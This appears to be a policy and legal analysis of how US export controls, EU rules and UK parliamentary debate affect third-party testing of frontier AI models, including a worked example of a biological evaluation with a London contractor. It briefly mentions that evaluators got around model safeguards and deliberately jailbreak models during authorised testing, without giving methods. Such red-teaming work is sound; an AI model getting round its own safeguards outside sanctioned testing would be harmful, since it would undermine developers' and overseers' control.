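| June 12 to 30 | Anthropic needed a license to give foreign persons access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Legal prohibition without a license, on disputed grounds |
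| September 1 | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute | Company's choice, possibly at the government's request |
| Reported September 24 | The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test first | Official request |
| Reported October 11 | The administration reversed the request | Request withdrawn |
| By December 2 | The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 | Company's choice |

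None of the reports about September mentions a license requirement. If there was none, Anthropic could lawfully have given the institute a login to Mythos 5.1, subject to the usual checks. But it had a good reason not to, because the Commerce Department could still reimpose its June requirement. A company in that position would probably treat a White House request as close to an order.

An evaluator that loses access should find out whether the cause is the law, an official request, or the developer's own decision. If the law prohibits access, the developer can apply for a license. If the developer is following an official request, there is no license to apply for, but the evaluator can ask whether the request covers it. The request reported in September was about a British government institute. Nothing in the reports suggests that it extended to private evaluators in London, although a cautious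 developer might have applied it to them. If the developer made the decision itself, the evaluator can negotiate, or say in its report that it didn't get access.

British politicians were already worrying about this before September. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* describes a July 7 report by the House of Commons science committee, which cited the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology. The additional data centers planned for Britain would help only partly, since a country with plenty of chips can still lack access to the best models.

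### The EU Code of Practice

The EU expects developers to let outsiders test their most capable models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators in many cases and to give them adequate access, information and time.

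The Code doesn't specify exactly how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, without saying when an evaluator needs each kind. The Code is more specific about time, suggesting that 20 business days are enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Waiting for US agencies to finish first would shorten such tests further unless the developer delayed the release.

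A US license requirement would greatly narrow a developer's choice of evaluators, but it wouldn't necessarily put the developer in breach of the Code. The Code doesn't require evaluators to be European, so a developer that can't share a model abroad could hire an American nonprofit with enough US persons on its staff. The Code also makes an exception for developers that search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. European evaluators would lose the most from a license requirement, along with anyone who wanted a second opinion from outside the United States.

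A direct conflict is more likely under the AI Act itself. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate these models, appoint outside experts and demand access, including to source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Because the Commission is a foreign organization under US law, a developer under a license requirement like the one in June could face a fine in Europe for refusing access and a penalty in the United States for granting it without a license. The developer could apply for a license and ask the Commission to wait, but the US government could deny the license and the Commission could refuse to wait.

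By contrast, an informal request from the White House doesn't excuse a company from a duty under European law. A developer that received one could reply that the AI Act left it no choice, but it couldn't give that reason for granting access to the British institute.

### "Guardrails for growth" and the case for statutory access

The idea of giving the UK institute similar powers came up in the House of Lords on June 16, four days after the license requirement began. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch and that Anthropic released them anyway. The member asked for a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models. Even access to every model for testing would not give the institute the power to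 delay a launch.

In October, a House of Commons committee began an inquiry into both questions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence first. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions on topics including their work with the institute.

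The resulting report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18. It identifies ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The second is a "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee praises the institute but stresses that it is not a regulator. It says that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", and does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when the institute disagrees with their own safety assessment. The committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap.

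The committee wants new legislation, including a duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside an international convention on AI safety. It acknowledges that the main difficulty with Britain acting alone is that most of the companies building the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond its jurisdiction.

The government had apparently not published a formal reply by December 7. By convention, governments answer committee reports within two months, so a reply is due around mid-January 2027. Before the report, AI minister Narayan (2026) had told committee chair Liam Byrne only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

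Since then, two senior members of the government have commented on the subject. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered a question from Byrne at a different parliamentary committee by setting out four principles for AI (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One was independent verification by outside experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not promise a law. US export controls would still apply to British experts embedded in San Francisco labs.

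Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds was more definite in a BBC interview on December 6, opposing a legal duty to test models independently before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He argued that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. According to the Guardian, officials also feared that creating a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American models. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

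Reynolds's fear is reasonable, since a company that dislikes a testing law could release its models in Britain later or not at all. But the institute lost access in September without any such law, so avoiding legislation doesn't protect access either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest instead that the institute should rely less on early access. It could, for example, help British testing companies grow and do more research on how to verify what AI developers and agents do.

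A statutory power would probably help most against informal requests, because it would give a developer a legal reason to share a model when the White House preferred that it wait. It would do little against a US license requirement, because Parliament can't authorize an export from California. Byrne's approach also would not have covered Mythos 5.1, the model that started the September dispute. That model was available only to American organizations, so Parliament would have had no British sales to attach a condition to.

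## How do testing organizations get legal advice and act on it?

No evaluator appears to have published the export control advice it received, so it isn't possible to say how any particular organization handles the subject. But the rules determine most of the steps a lawyer would take. The lawyer would list what the evaluator will receive, classify it, find out who will see it and where, and check whether any exclusions or exceptions apply. The evaluator could then apply for a license, reorganize the test or decline it.

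### What is on record

METR's dealings with lawyers are the best documented. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, announced in May that it had advised METR on structuring, negotiating and launching a risk assessment of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had technical access to the models and reviewed non-public information. It wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages. The announcement doesn't mention export controls, so it's unclear whether METR got advice on them from this firm or any other source.

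METR's own publications don't answer the question either. None of the titles in its *Updates*, which go back to 2023, is about export control advice. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (October 2024) is about a plan to make companies report on their largest models and computing clusters. Apollo Research, SecureBio and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations, don't appear to have published anything about such advice. The closest public statement is from a developer, OpenAI, in its 2025 request for general authorizations for weapons-related tests.

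Testing organizations and their lawyers have ordinary reasons to keep this advice private. Conversations between a lawyer and a client are privileged, so courts and agencies generally can't demand them, and a client that publishes the advice may lose that protection. Law firms also have a duty of confidentiality, and Neal & Leroy anonymizes or withholds clients' identities where it applies.

The evaluator's contract with the developer usually restricts publication further. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether bad actors could fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. OpenAI gave METR transcripts from tests of another model that OpenAI had fine-tuned the same way. Before METR published its review, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers such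 drafts confidential. Transcripts like the ones METR received can contain controlled technology. Nobody has said publicly whether these did, and a memo on the question would have had to describe them.

In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, since that reveals information by exclusion. An organization with such a policy could hardly publish legal advice about a single test, so the lack of published advice doesn't show that evaluators don't take any.

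### A biological test with a contractor in London

Suppose a nonprofit in San Francisco agrees to test an unreleased model's knowledge of listed pathogens and toxins. All its employees are US persons, but it hires a virologist in London as a contractor for three weeks. The virologist is British and has never held another nationality. The developer runs the model in California and offers logins to a version without safeguards.

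The lawyer starts by listing everything that will change hands. For a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex software, updated answers to a questionnaire about risk, and remote access to both the final model and a "railfree" version. The nonprofit's list would also include the documents it creates itself, such as the questions, answer key, transcripts and draft report, which it might easily overlook because nobody sends them to it.

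The next step is to classify each item. According to BIS, the US exporter is responsible for classifying what it exports. The developer should therefore tell the nonprofit how it classified the setup guide and any briefing, which are probably EAR99, and the nonprofit must classify whatever it sends to London. Unpublished instructions for producing a pathogen listed in ECCN 1C351 generally fall under ECCN 1E001. Instructions for turning an agent into a weapon may be ITAR technical data. A login has no ECCN, but the lawyer would ask the developer in writing whether a BIS letter covers the model.

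A lawyer usually can't tell whether a laboratory protocol would work or whether it adds anything to published papers, so a biologist has to help classify it. That biologist should be a US person, because they will read the most sensitive material before anyone knows whether it is export-controlled.

The lawyer then finds out who will see each item, where they are and what nationalities they hold. Sending a transcript to London is an export to Britain whatever the virologist's nationality. If the virologist were a Singaporean on a British work visa, letting them read it could also be a deemed reexport to Singapore. A three-week contractor doesn't qualify for the concessions that cover permanent employees. The lawyer should also ask about the virologist's other employer, any travel during the contract, and who can read files on the cloud service that stores the transcripts.

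Most of the pathogen technology can go to London without a license because Britain belongs to the Australia Group, but technology for producing ricin and saxitoxin needs one. The ITAR exemption for Britain doesn't cover biological agents, so the virologist would need DDTC's approval to see any ITAR data. The nonprofit also can't rely on the fundamental research exclusion if the developer may withhold results from publication.

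The nonprofit could apply for licenses, but a first license can take a month or more and the contract lasts three weeks. It could also decline the project or do it without the virologist, but reorganizing the test is probably better. The virologist would write the questions and the answer key from their own knowledge. The American employees would run the sessions, set aside every answer that involves the two toxins or weapons, and send the rest to London for grading.

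The virologist shouldn't have a login under this arrangement, even though using a hosted model is probably not an export in itself. This test is meant to produce dangerous answers, and anyone with a login would read them before a reviewer could remove ITAR data.

Reorganizing has drawbacks. The American staff have to grade the toxin answers without their best specialist, and the virologist has to check British export law before uploading the answer key. If the developer is mainly worried about toxins, this version of the test would not serve its purpose. The nonprofit should then either look for an American toxicologist or ask the developer to wait for a license.

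The lawyer would normally record the facts, the classifications and the decision in a memo. The decision depends on those facts, so someone has to go through the steps again if they change, for example if the developer later offers fine-tuning or the virologist decides to work from Dubai for a week.

### Asking the government

An evaluator that can't resolve a question with its lawyer can ask an agency. The official times below are in calendar days unless otherwise noted in the table.

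| Request | Who may file | Official time | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS classification request | US or foreign parties with enough technical detail about the item | 14 days | Gives the item's ECCN or says that it is EAR99; doesn't prove that the EAR apply rather than the ITAR |
| BIS advisory opinion | Anyone, in writing | 30 days | Gives BIS's interpretation of the EAR, or says whether a transaction needs a license and is likely to get one; doesn't commit BIS to granting it |
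| DDTC commodity jurisdiction request | Anyone, but DDTC generally accepts requests only from the manufacturer or its authorized representative | Preliminary response in 10 working days; the filer can ask for faster processing after 45 days | Determines whether the ITAR cover the item; doesn't permit an export |
| BIS license application | Someone in the United States for an export; a foreign evaluator can apply for a reexport | 90 days, excluding pauses | Permits the transfer it describes, subject to conditions |

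An organization with real doubt about whether the ITAR apply should file a commodity jurisdiction request before asking BIS for a classification. BIS warns that nobody may cite its classifications as evidence that the government has found an item to be subject to the EAR. A nonprofit that obtained an ECCN from BIS for a transcript and then sent the transcript to London could therefore still have violated the ITAR.

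eCFR's *§ 120.12 Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* doesn't require the filer to register with DDTC first. The form is also fairly short. The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimates four hours per request and about 300 requests a year. The difficulty is the department's preference for hearing from the manufacturer. It is unclear who the "manufacturer" of a model's answer is, since the developer built the model but the evaluator drew out the answer. The nonprofit should ask the developer for an authorization letter. If the developer doesn't respond, the nonprofit can file with an explanation of why it has no letter, and the department will decide whether to process the request.

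Even a favorable answer from DDTC would only identify the agency responsible for licensing, as BIS's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request* explains. If that agency is BIS, the nonprofit still has to find the ECCN and work out whether it needs a license.

A classification request can cover up to six items. The filer recommends a classification for each, or explains why it can't, and attaches technical specifications. BIS's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets a useful 14-day limit for a response. But the filer has to describe each item, and it can't describe answers a model hasn't given yet. An evaluator could instead submit a few transcripts from an older model. The classification wouldn't cover the new model's answers, but it would help the evaluator sort its questions.

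An advisory opinion is better suited to a general question, such as whether fine-tuning a hosted model from London is an export. Asking carries some risk. The Commerce Department treated remote access as an export in June 2026, so BIS might give a stricter answer than its older opinions suggest, and the evaluator couldn't easily ignore it. But an evaluator that plans to rely on an aggressive interpretation for years would be better off knowing BIS's view.

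Other evaluators may have already asked BIS about AI testing and received important answers that were never published. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* contains only a selection of its opinions, some of them redacted. The most recent one listed is from September 2023 and concerns the word "gene" in a control list entry.

License applications take longer because other departments review them. BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* gives BIS nine days for initial processing. BIS can then decide the application or refer it to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. An agency that misses this deadline counts as having no objection. The State Department chairs the Shield, the interagency group for chemical and biological items. If the agencies disagree, the dispute can go through several committees and eventually reach the President.

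The 90-day limit excludes the time an applicant takes to answer questions and the time spent on most checks of the recipient. If BIS finds that the transfer needs no license, it returns the application with a statement saying so, which is useful to have. According to BIS, an applicant has 45 days from the date on the notice to appeal an adverse decision. Applications for ITAR licenses go to DDTC under separate procedures.

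Few of these requests can be resolved during a test that lasts a week or two, so an evaluator should ask about the kinds of material it expects to handle before it has a particular test to run. It also needs the developer's consent if the request would disclose confidential information. DDTC may share what it receives with other agencies.

### Who counts as the exporter

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. The ITAR do not explicitly define the term but use it in much the same way.

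Just Security argues that when a closed model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the model. The company decides who gets access and which safeguards to use, and the foreign user can't be the exporter because they are the recipient. The argument is persuasive when a developer gives the London virologist a login directly.

A nonprofit looks more like the exporter if it connects the model to its own testing software and lets a virologist in London read the answers in that software. The nonprofit then decides who receives the information, and the developer may not even know that someone in London is involved. There is little doubt that the nonprofit is the exporter if it downloads a transcript and emails it to London.

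The EAR also forbid causing or aiding a violation, so someone other than the exporter can be liable. A developer that knew about the virologist and said nothing might be liable too.

Civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on fault. An employee who mistakenly sends a controlled transcript to London still causes a violation, even if the nonprofit had a good plan and a careful lawyer. According to Just Security, a user's jailbreak doesn't automatically relieve the developer of liability. Evaluators jailbreak models deliberately and with the developer's permission, so neither the evaluator nor the developer could claim to be surprised by a dangerous answer.

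### What the contract should cover

Evaluators have said more publicly about confidentiality terms than about export control terms. METR conducted its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The understanding was that they would check for confidential material, not conclusions they disliked. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

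Standards for outside testing are also developing. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency to which METR staff contributed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes technical, procedural and contractual security measures and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google supported the project, and developers and evaluators took part in the workshops that informed it. The paper is about security, but the same division of responsibility would work for export controls.

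For the London project, the contract should do the following:

- The developer states how it has classified everything it provides and whether a government letter covers the model. It promises to tell the nonprofit immediately if either changes.
- Both sides agree on who may take part and from which countries.
- The nonprofit classifies the model's answers before sending them abroad, and the contract says who applies for any license and what happens to the schedule in the meantime.
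- Either side can stop a session if an answer may be controlled, without breaching the contract.
- The nonprofit may show confidential material to its own lawyers, and to BIS or DDTC where necessary.

Without the last term, a nonprofit that discovered a violation might worry that reporting it would breach the nondisclosure agreement. Negotiating permission at that point would be much harder, since the developer might also be liable.

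Hurel and colleagues list compromised credentials and persistent access among the main security risks. METR reported in its list of updates that attackers stole a key to already public models earlier in 2026, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could be much worse, so the contract should specify who cancels a login and how quickly.

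A contract can't change who is liable to the government for an export control violation. The developer can promise to pay the nonprofit's fine, but BIS can still impose it on the nonprofit. A small nonprofit should be careful about promising to cover the developer's losses, since an unlimited obligation could bankrupt it.

### Penalties, records and voluntary disclosure

According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum civil penalty under the EAR is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025. The Commerce Department is supposed to adjust it every year, but eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still contained the 2025 adjustment in August 2026. The ITAR's maximum civil penalty is over $1.2 million for most violations.

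These limits apply to each violation. If the nonprofit sent 40 controlled transcripts to London without a license and BIS counted them separately, the maximum penalty would be about $15 million. BIS would be very unlikely to seek close to that much for an honest mistake, and it closes many cases with a warning letter. But the high maximum gives BIS a lot of leverage in a negotiation.

BIS's enforcement procedure adds to the pressure to settle. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, which CustomsMobile reproduces, if a case doesn't settle before BIS issues formal charges, the charges may include more violations than BIS first proposed, and the penalty may be larger. A nonprofit that can't afford a long dispute may settle even when it has a good defense.

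BIS can also deny export privileges, which would probably harm an evaluator more than a fine would. An organization under a denial order can't take part in transactions subject to the EAR, including receiving unpublished software and technology from American developers, even when the material is EAR99.

For the London project, the export records that the nonprofit must keep for five years should include the developer's written answers, the classifications, the results of the list checks, and the dates on which the virologist received each transcript. It makes sense to store this factual record separately from the lawyer's advice, so that the nonprofit can give it to BIS without disclosing privileged material.

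If the nonprofit discovers that it sent the virologist a transcript about ricin, it should stop sharing the file, preserve the evidence and call its lawyer. The lawyer will consider a voluntary disclosure. Under the export control statute, a record of cooperation in disclosing violations is a mitigating factor, according to a 2024 BIS document.

Under the EAR, an organization reporting a significant violation first notifies BIS and then has 180 days to submit a full account. Minor or technical violations need only a short report. The ITAR allow 60 days for the full account. A disclosure counts as voluntary only if it arrives before the government learns of the violation from someone else. If the developer reports first, the nonprofit may get no credit, so the two should talk to each other quickly.

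If the nonprofit discloses, it admits a violation that BIS might never have found, and it may lose the developer's trust. If the virologist deleted a single transcript unread, a lawyer might reasonably advise recording the mistake and fixing the procedure instead. Disclosure is almost certainly the better choice if the virologist read a folder of controlled transcripts over several days.

### What law firms advised after June 2026

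After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, several law firms published advice for developers and corporate customers, not evaluators. These firms sell the services they recommend. Mayer Brown, for example, ended its analysis by offering to help clients engage with the government and assess their exposure to future controls. The advice may still be correct, but a firm has little reason to tell potential clients that they don't need to act.

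The law firm Greenberg Traurig gave the most practical advice. It told companies to identify every tool that could call the restricted models and every foreign user who could access them, then disable or reroute those connections. It also recommended recording when access stopped and which model replaced the restricted one. Most of these steps are inexpensive and don't require a lawyer.

Greenberg Traurig warned that software may automatically switch to another model when the one it uses becomes unavailable. An ordinary customer might welcome that, but an evaluator could attribute one model's answers to another. An evaluator should therefore make its testing software stop instead.

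Mayer Brown focused on whether the June letter was lawful and offered two readings of it. On the broad reading, any foreign person's remote use of an AI service could need a license, as could foreign employees' work on AI infrastructure. On the narrow reading, BIS was concerned only with the covered models' ability to help with cyberattacks. The broad reading would put nearly all foreign testing at risk, while the narrow one would mainly affect tests of models with strong hacking abilities. The letter required a license for every foreign person, but only for two models, so its text doesn't settle which reading is right.

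HSF Kramer advised companies to review their supplier contracts and prepare for a sudden loss of access. It also suggested that cooperating with the government may bring faster and better results than suing. It cited Anthropic, which negotiated and saw the controls lifted within weeks. This is only one case, and it can't be compared with the result of a lawsuit because no court ruled on the customer suit. Anthropic also had much more to offer the government than an evaluator would, and the Commerce Department may not notice a small nonprofit's cooperation.

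The June letter imposed a license requirement that covered foreign persons. The law firm HSF Kramer got both points wrong when it described the letter as a "cease-and-desist directive" against access by foreign nationals. Lawyers often write client notes within days of an event, so an evaluator should ask its own counsel to read the government's text before acting on one. HSF Kramer also noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. Evaluators should expect more developers to ask for this information.

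Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) was more cautious. It acknowledged that the immediate crisis was over but argued that the terms for ending the controls deserved scrutiny. That caution was reasonable because the department had kept the option of reimposing the requirement.

### What this costs a small evaluator

Evaluators don't publish their legal bills. As a rough illustration, 25 hours of an export lawyer's time at $900 an hour would cost $22,500, which could be a large share of the budget for a three-week test. METR could easily pay that, but a five-person nonprofit might avoid biological tests or foreign specialists rather than pay for the advice.

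Government fees are a smaller concern. BIS doesn't charge for license applications, although DDTC registration starts at $3,000 a year. Staff time is harder to avoid, because the lawyer needs facts that only the evaluator has. The State Department estimates that a jurisdiction request takes four hours, which seems low for someone filing their first one about an AI transcript.

An evaluator can reduce its legal fees by doing the first and third steps itself and sending the lawyer a complete list of items, people and places. It can also pay once for a general memo on its usual tests and ask for new advice only when a project differs from them. The AI Evaluator Forum or a similar group could commission a model contract and a standard questionnaire for developers, which members could share without revealing anything about their own tests.

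The developer could reasonably pay for some of the evaluator's legal advice, since it needs the evaluation and is exposed to liability too. But the developer's lawyers represent only the developer. They may prefer to exclude every foreign tester, which protects the developer and does it little harm but deprives the evaluator of people it needs. An evaluator that accepts the money should still choose its own lawyer.

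Legal costs may also affect who does the testing. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting among the outside organizations that AI companies have used for evaluations. Unlike a small group of virologists, a large consulting firm can spread the cost of export lawyers over many clients. If developers choose evaluators partly for their ability to handle the paperwork, the specialists who would have asked the best questions may be passed over.
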